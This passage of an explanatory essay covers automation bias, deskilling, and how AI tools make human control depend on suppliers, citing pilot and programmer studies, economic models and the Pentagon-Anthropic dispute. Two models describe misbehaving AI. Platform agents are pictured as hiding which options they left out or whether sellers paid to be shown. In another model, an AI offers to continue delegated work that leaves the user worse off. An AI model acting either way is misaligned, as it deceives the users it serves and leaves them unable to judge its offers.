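The model helps to explain why, according to the 2010 review, complacency affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be overcome with simple practice". People who spend hours with a machine that nearly always works are mostly practising not needing to check it. The review found that automation bias also affects experts and people working in teams, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Training can still have some effect, however. In a second experiment by Skitka, students who had learned about automation bias made fewer errors of commission but just as many of omission. Having a partner made no difference.

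Studies disagree about whether expertise reduces automation bias. In one, experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones, while others found experts less prone to bias. The model explains complacency better than it explains automation bias as a whole. It attributes complacency to competition between tasks, but a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias, mainly in medical work, even when people had only one task. Part of the bias must therefore come from people saving effort and trusting the machine too much.

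### Advice from current AI models

The aids in these experiments were alarms, checklists and diagnostic messages, which users could usually check against a gauge. A current AI model can advise on almost anything, and checking its answer may take as long as doing the work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and those with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. Attitudes cannot be assigned at random, so the second result is weaker evidence of a cause. The result about effort is more worrying for workplaces, because approving an AI's suggestion usually takes one click and rejecting it means doing the task oneself.

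Studies of automation bias may exaggerate how strong it is among people who care about the outcome. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025 survey) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Where domain experts did something close to their real work, researchers found much weaker bias or none. The survey therefore suggests that lack of incentive causes much of the bias in the literature. This is more reassuring about a specialist with one difficult case than about an employee who clears several hundred routine suggestions a day, because the employee's position is closer to the online worker's.

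People can also rely on automation too little. Parasuraman and Riley called this "disuse" and blamed it mostly on false alarms. With AI advice, disuse may be more common than overreliance in some settings. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both military cadets and members of the public were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. Both mistakes are failures to tell good advice from bad.

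### When deferring is the sensible choice

It can be rational to check a reliable machine only rarely, though much of this research treats a missed failure as a fault in the person. Checks take time, so a check is worth making if the chance that it will catch an error, multiplied by the harm it would prevent, is greater than the cost of that time. If a machine errs once in 10,000 cases and each error costs £1,000, even a perfect check is worth only ten pence a case. Complacency means checking less than the machine's failures warrant, so a person who checks as often as they should is not complacent, even though they will still miss some failures.

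Parasuraman and colleagues' 1993 experiment is open to this reply because it compared groups with each other rather than with an ideal rate of checking. The failures to check in Skitka's study are harder to excuse, because her students only needed to glance at gauges that were always right, and those who didn't look steered no better as a result.

Most users of an AI model, however, have no perfect gauge. They have their own judgement, which may be worse than the machine's. Suppose that an aid is right 95% of the time and a person 80% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that each case has two possible answers. In 1,000 cases, the expected results are:

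| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid right** | 760 | 190 |
| **Aid wrong** | 40 | 10 |

The person and the aid disagree in 230 cases. Because there are only two possible answers, one of them must be right each time, and the aid is right in 190 of the 230, or about 83%. Deferring is therefore sensible in each disagreement, as long as the person knows nothing more about the case. Someone who always defers gets 950 cases right, while someone who always follows their own judgement gets 800. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) presents the philosophical version of this reasoning, the "track-record" argument that if an authority reliably outperforms you, mixing your own view into its verdict will tend to make you less accurate.

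Yet a person who always defers catches none of the aid's 50 errors, and removing that person would not change any result. Their control is nominal, even though each of their decisions was reasonable. The second step of the argument therefore does not depend on people being lazy or gullible, because sensible people with a good machine will also stop exercising control. Blaming them or urging them to be more vigilant does not address the cause.

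The same numbers are also evidence against the argument. A vigilant person who overruled the aid at every disagreement would catch 40 errors but introduce 190 new ones. If this person's attention faded, the results would get no worse, because the person was never an effective check on the machine and would lose only a formal role.

This changes if the person can tell which cases are doubtful. Suppose that something strikes them as odd in 30 of the 40 disagreements where the aid is wrong, but in only ten of the 190 where it is right, and that they overrule it only then. They correct 30 errors and introduce ten, which raises the total from 950 to 970, more than either the person or the aid could achieve alone. With these numbers, overruling the aid when in doubt raises the total if doubt is more than 4.75 times as likely in disagreements where the aid is wrong as in those where it is right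 (190 divided by 40). A person who meets this condition can improve on the aid's results even if they are less accurate than it on average.

Lange thinks users should defer to a system unless they have grounds for doubt. He lists four: the case lies outside the area in which the system has been validated, there is evidence that the system is biased or makes recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system reaches a different conclusion, or the user knows something relevant that the system plausibly did not take into account. Lange sees this as a reason for human control that does not rest on moral or political values, since someone has to be there to notice the exceptions. The user must know the field and the system well enough to recognise them.

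Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, but is not confident. A scoring system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent people who live from one short job to the next, but defers anyway because the system is usually right. That record is a good reason to defer in general, but the officer has a specific reason to think this case is an exception.

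Even a person who cannot tell which cases are doubtful can help if they form an opinion before seeing the aid's. In the example, the aid is wrong in 17% of the cases where the two disagree and in just over 1% of those where they agree. A second reviewer who looked only at the 230 disagreements would see 40 of the aid's 50 errors. Complacency can therefore do harm even where deferring to the aid would be right, because a person who has stopped forming their own opinions never disagrees with it, and there are no disagreements to show which cases need a second review. The example also treats all mistakes as equally serious. Where one kind is far worse, a 17% chance that the person is right may be enough reason to act on their view. For example, few people would stay in a building with a 17% chance of a gas leak.

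All of this assumes that the person's errors are independent of the aid's. A person who learned the job from the aid may have learned its mistakes as well. In the extreme case, they make all 50 of the aid's errors and 150 others. They still score 80% without the aid, but they now disagree with it only in those 150 other cases, where the aid is right, so no disagreement could lead anyone to one of the aid's errors. A test of unaided performance would not distinguish this person from one whose errors are independent, unless the testers also checked whether the person's mistakes match the aid's.

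## Losing track of the situation and losing the skill

When an automated system fails, the operator may be unable to take over even if an alarm has brought their full attention back to it. They may not know what the system has been doing, or they may have forgotten how to do its job. An onlooker cannot easily tell which, because in both cases a person with the right title and controls does the wrong thing or nothing. A short briefing can restore an expert's grasp of the situation, but not a lost skill.

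Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, put rough timescales on the difference. A person's readiness to make decisions rises and falls over minutes or hours, while the competence behind it builds up and wears away over weeks to years. They warn that a design that restores only the readiness may deliver "the experience of agency without its substance". These claims are theoretical rather than measured, but they suggest a practical test, in which an operator who has failed to take over gets a full briefing and plenty of time, then tries again. If they succeed, they had lacked only information, but if they fail again, they probably lack the skill.

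### Out of the loop

People watching an automated process tend to respond to its failures more slowly and less well than people controlling it themselves. Engineering psychologists call this the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, list four problems. Operators become less vigilant and trust the computer too much, both failures of attention. They also lose *situation awareness*, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Their manual skills also decay.

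Kaber and Endsley describe two aviation accidents of the 1980s that involved a lack of awareness. An engine on a Boeing 747 over the Pacific gradually lost power, and the autopilot compensated so well that the crew did not notice until it could no longer do so. The jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the pilots recovered it. At Detroit in 1987, a Northwest Airlines crew took off without realizing that the wing flaps and slats were in the wrong position. They surely knew how to set the flaps, but the automatic warning that should have alerted them had failed. All but one of the people on board died.

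In an experiment published in 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system and then made the system fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do next. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Lost skill is an unlikely explanation, because a laboratory session is too short for a skill to fade. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing of information. People have to keep the current situation in mind to choose each step themselves, but they can approve a program's choice without working out what the situation is.

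Kaber and Endsley studied which parts of a task a person should keep. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes on a screen before the boxes reached the centre. The computer took over different shares of the work, on a ten-level scale covering monitoring, devising options, choosing between them and carrying them out. In some trials the automation failed three times, and the students worked by hand for a minute each time. In others the simulation froze while they answered questions about what was on the screen and what would happen next.

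The students dealt with the most boxes when they devised the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out. But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports that people recovered less well from automation failures when they had not been involved in carrying out the task. The help that most improved routine work therefore also made failures harder to handle, which a designer would miss by testing the system only while it works.

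Whether operators who have lost track of the situation can still exercise control depends mainly on how much time they have. Bainbridge's plant operators had time to catch up because they came in before their shift began. The crew of a stalling jet doesn't have that time, and neither does someone with ten seconds to veto a strike. Their skill may be intact, and a good briefing would make them capable again, but the machine will have acted before they can be briefed.

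### Pilots with the automation off

*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill because a tool has taken over the practice that maintained it. Airline pilots are a good group to study because they learned to fly by hand and many then spent years supervising automation. In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up surprisingly well, but their ability to recall procedures and do the other mental work of flying had deteriorated significantly.

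In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked whether automation has the same effect on working pilots, who are supposed to follow the flight even while a computer flies it. They put 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. Eleven of the 16 said they at least sometimes flew without the autopilot to maintain their skills. Only two ever switched off the flight director as well, a display that tells the pilot how to move the controls.

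The pilots still flew well with both switched off. On the arrival, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses. They missed seven of 48 assigned speeds by more than ten knots, compared with four when the autopilot was flying. This difference could easily be due to chance. Casner and colleagues concluded that these skills were rusty but largely intact.

The pilots had much more trouble with the mental tasks that the flight computer normally handles. They had to navigate by radio beacons, which they had all learned to do but no longer practised. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, but four failed to set the final approach course printed on their charts, three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant error.

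The researchers also secretly disabled the system that normally announces instrument faults, then introduced faults. When the altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong. Only 11 visibly compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. In another test, every airspeed reading was false, and 15 of the 16 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots set off that warning at least four times.

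Many of the navigation errors came from losing track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next. These pilots were flying the aircraft themselves, so their errors seem different from the out-of-the-loop problem. Their skill at staying aware of the situation seems to have faded. If an air traffic controller told such a pilot the aircraft's position, the pilot might lose track of it again ten minutes later, so a quick correction is enough only for someone who still knows how to stay aware.

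Every couple of minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their navigation skills unless they follow along while the computer navigates. But the study had only 16 pilots, and the correlation could also mean that some people are less attentive whether they or the computer is flying. There is also no record of how well these pilots navigated when they did it every day, so the decline is inferred, though the 1971 results make it plausible.

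Hand-flying skill looks less secure in larger studies. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand on basic instruments. They compared four equal groups of captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots did worse, and recent practice predicted performance significantly better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

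Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, give an idea of how large the loss can be. They tested only the two extreme groups:

| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots tested | 27 | 30 |
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Average landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
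| Pilots who exceeded the limits of a licensing test | 7 | 2 |

The captains had more than four times the experience but failed at a much higher rate. They were also 20 years older on average and flew a far heavier aircraft, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann's four groups come closer to doing so because they separate rank from type of flying.

These results conflict with Casner's less than they seem to. Casner's pilots were volunteers, and Haslbeck and colleagues warn that volunteers for such tests tend to be more skilled. Casner also counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann compared how far pilots strayed from the ideal path. Short-haul pilots have autopilots too, in almost the same cockpit as long-haul pilots, but they make several times as many landings. The loss of skill therefore seems to come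 from lack of practice rather than from automation itself. Automation usually reduces practice, but an airline can decide how much practice its pilots get.

### Newcomers who never learn

Margondai and colleagues point out that people who have lost a skill, such as rusty pilots, relearn it faster than they first learned it. But someone who starts out with the tool may have nothing to relearn. In *never-skilling*, a newcomer never acquires a skill because the tool does the work through which people used to learn it. Some of the younger hunters in Igloolik were in this position. Mitchell and colleagues fear that users of AI agents may also never build up the knowledge they would need to step in when an agent goes wrong.

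Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied the beginning of this process in 52 software engineers, most of them junior. The engineers used the programming language Python every week but did not know Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

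The group with AI scored 50% on average, against 67% for the group that worked by hand. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, reports that the gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, or finding errors in code and working out their cause. This is the skill a person most needs when supervising AI-written code. The engineers without AI ran into more errors during the work, and the researchers suspect that fixing those errors taught them to debug.

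Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Twelve engineers had it write or repair their code, and when they were grouped by approach, the group averages ranged from 24% to 39%. Another 12 asked it to explain the code it wrote, or asked only about concepts and did the coding themselves. They averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people who had no AI. These approaches were not randomly assigned, so people who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway. Some of the groups also had as few as two people.

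That quiz came straight after the task, so it does not show whether the gap lasts. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a study of 55 students that included a follow-up after 48 hours. Students who had used AI scored 0.41 out of 1 on a quiz about their own work immediately after handing it in, against 0.53 for the others, and they were still behind at the follow-up. By then, 12 of the 29 AI users could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with one of the 26 other students. The recall result is limited evidence of lost skill, because people can be expected to forget lines they did not write, and someone who cannot recall a line may still be able to write a good one. The students without AI had also spent nearly twice as long with the material on one task.

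Employers who see only AI-assisted work cannot tell which newcomers are learning, so they may not notice that newcomers are learning less. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of AI help, then alone again. They consistently did better with AI than they did afterwards without it. In the final phase, those who had asked for help got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, although weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

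AI help does not necessarily have this effect. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, notes that the results of controlled studies vary substantially with how the AI and the learner interact, and a good explanation may teach the learner something when a finished answer does not. Fan adds that no one has shown AI to erode skill learning across a whole population. AI companies' usage data record what people do with the tool but not what they could do without it, so these data cannot show whether such erosion is happening.

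### Why a better checker can leave a weaker fallback

Employers usually decide how much practice pilots and junior programmers get, and practice costs money. Gan and Gan (2026) model that decision in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. Their example is an organisation that uses AI to help maintain important software. Staff review each change using an automated checker, which is sometimes unavailable. In each period, the organisation chooses how much work staff should do by hand as practice and how much training to pay for. Staff lose 15% of their skill each period unless practice or training makes up the loss.

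The model measures the reviewers' performance with a standard index called d′ ("d-prime"). A reviewer who flagged every change would catch every error, so the share of errors caught (the *hit rate*) means little without the share of sound changes wrongly flagged (the *false-alarm rate*). The index combines the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0, 91.1% becomes about 1.348 and 5% becomes about −1.645. A reviewer who flags sound and faulty changes equally often has a d′ of zero, and d′ rises as the reviewer gets better at telling them apart.

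Gan and Gan compare three checkers of different quality, with the false-alarm rate held at 5%. With the intermediate checker, reviewers catch 91.1% of errors, so d′, a measure of how well they distinguish errors from correct work, is 1.348 + 1.645 = 2.993. When that checker is unavailable, the same reviewers catch 50.0% of errors, and d′ falls to 0 + 1.645 = 1.645.

If the people and the checker supply independent evidence, the squares of their d′ values add up. The combined figure of 2.993 squared is about 8.96. The people account for 2.71 of this (1.645 squared), and the checker for the other 6.25. Suppose that extra training would raise the people's share by 1, to 3.71. Its effect depends on what the checker is contributing:

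- With no checker, detection would rise from 50% to about 61%.
- With the intermediate checker, it would rise from 91.1% to about 93.5%.
- With the best checker, which contributes 16, the same reviewers would go from about 99.6% to 99.7%.

The training is the same each time, but the better the working checker, the fewer additional errors it catches. An organisation that weighs costs against benefits will therefore buy less of it. The simulation follows this choice over many periods, and these are the results after the checker has worked without a break for a long time and then fails:

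| Checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Replacing the worst checker with the best raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works, but lowers it from 75.0% to 21.5% at the moment the checker fails. People with no training for the task would catch 12.6%, so the staff who work with the best checker are not much better than beginners, though they are still formally the reviewers.

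The organisation is acting sensibly by its own standards. In this comparison it bears the full harm of every missed error and foresees the loss of skill. Its total expected cost per period, which includes practice, training and that harm, falls from 1.835 with the worst checker to 1.203 with the intermediate one and 0.701 with the best, in arbitrary units. Over the long run, including interruptions, it misses 15.0% of errors with the worst checker and 8.8% with the best. During interruptions alone, however, it misses 23.0% with the worst checker and 41.3% with the best.

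An organisation could also insist on being able to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. With the best checker, this would add 0.106, or about 15%, to its cost per period. The total of 0.807 would still be well below the cost with either of the other checkers. These results therefore give no reason to refuse the better tool, but they do suggest spending some of the savings on practice wherever performance in an emergency matters more than the average. An organisation that passes most of the harm on to others has less reason to spend on practice. If it bears only 30% of the harm, then even with the intermediate checker it catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%.

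#### Retraining after the failure

After ten periods, the gap between the best and worst checkers in the table has shrunk to about six points, but the simulation assumes that training works from the next period. Gan and Gan give a separate example with slower training. An organisation needs a skill level of 1 to meet its target and loses 10% of its skill each period. Any training it starts when the checker fails has no effect until four periods later, and it has to make four decisions before then.

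If the organisation's skill is exactly 1 when the checker fails, it meets the target for the first decision only. Its skill then falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 for the next three. To still have 1 at the fourth decision, it must start with 1/0.9³ = 1.372, or 37% more than it appears to need. Retraining that begins after the failure cannot improve any of the four decisions. The organisation can start with less if the outage ends early, if trainees who started beforehand finish in time, or if working by hand during the outage keeps people's skill up.

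#### What the result depends on

All these figures come from simulation or arithmetic, not from any real organisation. Gan and Gan chose illustrative inputs, including the 15% loss of skill per period and a checker that is unavailable a fifth of the time. The fallback would be stronger if skill declined more slowly or practice took fewer resources.

The model's central assumption is that human skill and the checker can substitute for each other. The result may not hold for tools that make expertise more valuable, for instance because only an expert can interpret their reports. In the model, substitution holds if reviewers are allowed to wrongly flag more than about 2.3% of sound changes, or if the working checker would catch at least half of the errors even with untrained staff. The model also treats people's errors as independent of the checker's, which is doubtful for staff who learned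 the job from the checker. Finally, it assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed; if nobody notices, staff won't use their own skill to compensate, however much they have.

No study has yet tested the full sequence in which a better checker leads to less practice, which then weakens unaided detection. Gan and Gan think the closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors' unaided detection fell after an AI aid was introduced, but that finding does not isolate the cause. Their model still adds to Bainbridge's account, in which operators lose skill as a side effect of how engineers divide the work. In the model, a well-informed employer deliberately lets the skill decline because maintaining it is no longer worthwhile.

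### When losing a skill does not matter

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. Printing, calculators and search engines later raised similar fears. Margondai and colleagues accept that none of these inventions caused human ability to collapse, but they think AI differs in three respects. It can take over judgement, whereas a calculator takes over only arithmetic. Companies often design AI products to maximise their use. And many AI systems adapt to their users, while the users practise less. The first point is the strongest, because people use their own judgement to notice when a calculator's answer makes no sense. The other two depend on the product, and neither applies to an autopilot, which can still leave pilots out of practice.

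The examples of writing and calculators show that losing a skill is not always worth preventing. The loss matters if someone will need the skill before they can recover it or find another way to do the job. Gan and Gan list several situations in which an organisation needs little or no human reserve: a second checker is good enough, the decision can wait, the organisation can safely suspend the service, or outside experts can arrive in time. For example, a software company that can freeze all changes until its checker is available again has little need for reviewers who can work unaided, whereas an airline cannot suspend a flight that is already in the air.

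One intermediate option during an outage is for the organisation with the best checker to let its reviewers wrongly flag 20% of sound changes instead of 5%. They would then catch 50.6% of errors at the start instead of 21.5%, without being any more skilled, but they would also hold up much more good work.

Colleagues can make up for some losses too. In Casner's simulator experiment, the researchers told the copilot not to point out problems or suggest solutions. A copilot on a real flight would be expected to do both, so the experiment probably overstates how often such errors would go uncorrected. A copilot who has flown the same automated aircraft for just as long and has lost the same skills offers less protection.

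A person can lose the ability to do a task and still be able to check it. Someone who has forgotten long division can still see that an answer is ten times too large. While the machine works, control depends mainly on being able to check it, and the ability to do the task by hand becomes essential only when the machine stops. But people often learn to check by doing, as the programmers' debugging scores suggest. Gan and Gan think simulations and other exercises might teach checking without the routine work, although somebody would have to test this for each task.

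Giving up a skill may be better overall even if the skill would sometimes be useful, as it is on average in Gan and Gan's simulation. That average assumes that errors are no more common when the checker is down than when it is working. If one event, such as a major software change, both disables the checker and introduces new errors, people have to do the most checking when they are least able to do it. An attacker who knew about an outage could introduce an error during it. If an outside company runs the checker, that company can decide when it stops working.

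## Dependence on the companies and states that supply the tools

A hospital that subscribes to an AI service for reading scans gains power *to* diagnose more patients than before. Once the hospital cannot manage without the service, the supplier gains power *over* the hospital. The third step of the argument is that regular reliance on a tool tends to bring both kinds of power.

### Need, alternatives and discretion

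In 1962 the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, which grows with B's need for what A controls and shrinks as B finds other ways to get it. If one farmer owns the only well in a village, the neighbours have to accept almost any terms. A second well would end most of the farmer's power, although the neighbours would need just as much water.

Suppliers can also depend on their customers, as when one customer provides half of a supplier's income. Emerson described four ways an unequal relationship can become more equal. The weaker party can learn to want less of what the other supplies, find another source, join forces with others in the same position, or make itself more valuable to the stronger party.

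When operators can no longer do a job by hand, their organization also becomes more dependent on the company that supplies the tool. A hospital whose radiologists can still read scans unaided has a slow but real alternative to its vendor. If their skill fades, the hospital loses that alternative, and the vendor gains power over the hospital without doing anything.

Emerson's rule concerns how much power one party has over another, while the philosopher Philip Pettit asks whether anything restrains that power. In his account, developed since the 1990s, one person dominates another by having unchecked discretion to interfere in the other's choices, even if the first never interferes. A slave with a kindly master may do as he likes all his life, but he is still dominated because he needs the master's permission. Power is not domination if the law or the people affected can effectively check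 it.

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that an unused power reduces freedom only to the extent that its holder is likely to use it. A hospital deciding how much to spend on a backup system should consider how likely an interruption is. But people who depend on someone often change their behaviour before that person interferes. A hospital that cannot manage without its vendor may keep quiet about the vendor's mistakes, and this would not be visible in a perfect service record.

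### When supply makes control conditional

The third step can be set out as an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. The tool adds to the user's control over a task.
2. The tool needs a continuing supply of something, such as new models, updates, data or a connection.
3. Leaving the supplier is costly.
4. The supplier has discretion over whether, and on what terms, to continue.
5. So the user's control over the task is conditional on the supplier's decisions.

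The premises hold for some tools and not for others:

| | Mains electricity | Software bought once and run offline | AI model on the supplier's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds control over the task | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the user can judge its output |
| Needs continuing supply | Yes, constantly | Only for updates | Yes, at every use |
| Leaving is costly | Yes | Sometimes, but the old copy still works | Often, and more so with long use |
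| Supplier has discretion | Little, under normal regulation | Only over later versions | A great deal, unless a contract limits it |

A user can depend heavily on a supplier and still keep most of its control if the supplier has little discretion. A hospital would suffer far more from losing electricity than from losing its scan reader, yet the electricity company does not control its medical decisions. In many countries the law requires the company to serve anyone who pays, and a regulator supervises its prices. The company also cannot use the current to influence a diagnosis. The hospital still needs a generator in case the supply fails, but such a failure is different from someone cutting the power to get something from the hospital. The hospital loses the protection of these limits if a government or an occupying army takes over the grid and uses it to apply pressure.

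Software that runs offline keeps working even if its maker goes bankrupt or disapproves of the user. Over the years it may stop running on new machines, and nobody will repair its security flaws. The user's control weakens only slowly, which leaves time to find a replacement. If the software must confirm its licence with the maker's server, the maker can disable it much sooner.

All four premises usually hold for an AI model on a supplier's servers. The supplier can refuse a request, replace the model or close the account, and a government can tell the supplier to do so. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the AI company behind the programming study described earlier, to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic called the order disproportionate but disabled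 both models worldwide, including for American users, whom the order did not target. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the events to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Most users had no relationship with Amazon or the officials involved, and no way to influence either.

A user can have real control over a tool even when that control depends on the supplier. While the service runs, a capable radiologist can accept or reject each of its suggestions. How much this reliance matters depends largely on whether the supplier can change or withdraw the service faster than the user can replace it. If a hospital needs six months to install another system and its contract promises one month's notice, it may have to rely for five months on what its staff can do unaided.

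### What suppliers let users see and steer

Even a supplier that does not plan to withdraw a tool decides how much of the tool's work the user can see and redirect. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) considers this problem for AI agents that shop, search and send messages for people. It classifies intermediaries by whether they represent one side or mediate between both, whose interests they serve, and how far they determine what the two sides can do. A lawyer represents one client and should serve that client's interests. The big online platforms mediate between buyers and sellers, serve their own interests and set the rules.

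A *platform agent* is an AI agent that a platform company controls and designs to serve the company's interests. Kapoor and colleagues expect most successful early agents to be platform agents, because platform companies already have the users, data and money. Someone shopping for a washing machine on a website can look for reviews elsewhere or go directly to the manufacturer. If they ask a platform agent to buy one instead, it may present only two machines, without revealing what it left out or whether a seller paid to be included.

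Switching to a rival also becomes harder the longer someone uses an agent, because an agent that has learned their habits over several years will serve them better than a new one. The company can enforce its own rules about what customers may do with the same techniques that stop an agent from doing harm.

Kapoor and colleagues propose *agent advocates*, which would act only for the user. An advocate could run on the user's computer or in an encrypted private cloud, where the user could see and control what it did and what data it collected. It could browse a platform for the user and leave out the advertising and tracking. The proposal rests on a forecast about agents that were still quite limited in 2025, rather than on measured harm. It also deals mainly with dependence on suppliers, so a user who left everything to an advocate could still lose the practice needed to check it.

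Suppliers may offer too little oversight for purely commercial reasons. *Delegation and Oversight* (Caro-Burnett, 2026) models a company that sells a range of AI products. Each product has a price, a limit on how much work the AI may do by itself, and a simpler or richer interface. A rich interface includes approval controls, activity logs, permission settings and tools for describing the task. Users differ in how much they gain from delegating work to the AI.

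The model gives work that the user does personally a value of 1, and flawless work by the AI a higher value, x. Errors reduce the value of the AI's work by an expected 1/(κθI), where θ is the AI's reliability on the task, I is the richness of the interface and κ is the general precision of the technology. Delegating is worthwhile for the user only if

x − 1/(κθI) ≥ 1.

The AI can either stop or offer to continue. The delegated work is worth x minus the expected loss from errors, 1/(κθI), where I is the richness of the interface. The AI offers to continue whenever this amount is at least 0, because its payoff in the model leaves out the value of 1 that the user gives up by delegating. Suppose that x is 1.5, κ is 1 and θ is 0.5. If I is 1, the expected loss is 2, the work is worth −0.5, and the AI stops. If I is 2, the loss falls to 1, the work is worth 0.5, and the AI offers to continue, although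 the user would get 1 by keeping the job. The user cannot observe θ and so cannot tell this offer from a good one. Better tools for guiding an AI can therefore also lead to more offers that the user should refuse.

Under certain assumptions about users and AI reliability, the most profitable product range offers more autonomous products with richer interfaces to the users who gain most from delegation. Caro-Burnett compared this prediction with 35 product configurations and found a correlation of 0.55 between autonomy and interface richness. Among 14 general commercial products, the correlation was 0.90. These figures illustrate the pattern but do not establish it, because Caro-Burnett chose the products and scored them with ChatGPT's help.

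In this model, the company provides logs and approval controls when customers will pay more for them, which is mostly when the tool is highly autonomous. A cautious customer who wants a less autonomous tool that they can supervise closely may not find one on general sale. Large organisations have more choice because they may be able to negotiate their own permissions, monitoring and limits on autonomy. Even so, the US Department of Defense, one of the largest customers, fell out with Anthropic over such limits.

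### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude could identify a target, determine that the criteria for an attack were met and launch the strike by itself.

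In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions on the use of its AI model, Claude, and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not deal with the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

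Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, cutting it off from defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

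Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for those that relied on it, such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which led to two court cases with different results:

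| | Section 3252, dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" the product |
| Court | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
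| Result | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

#### The ruling in California

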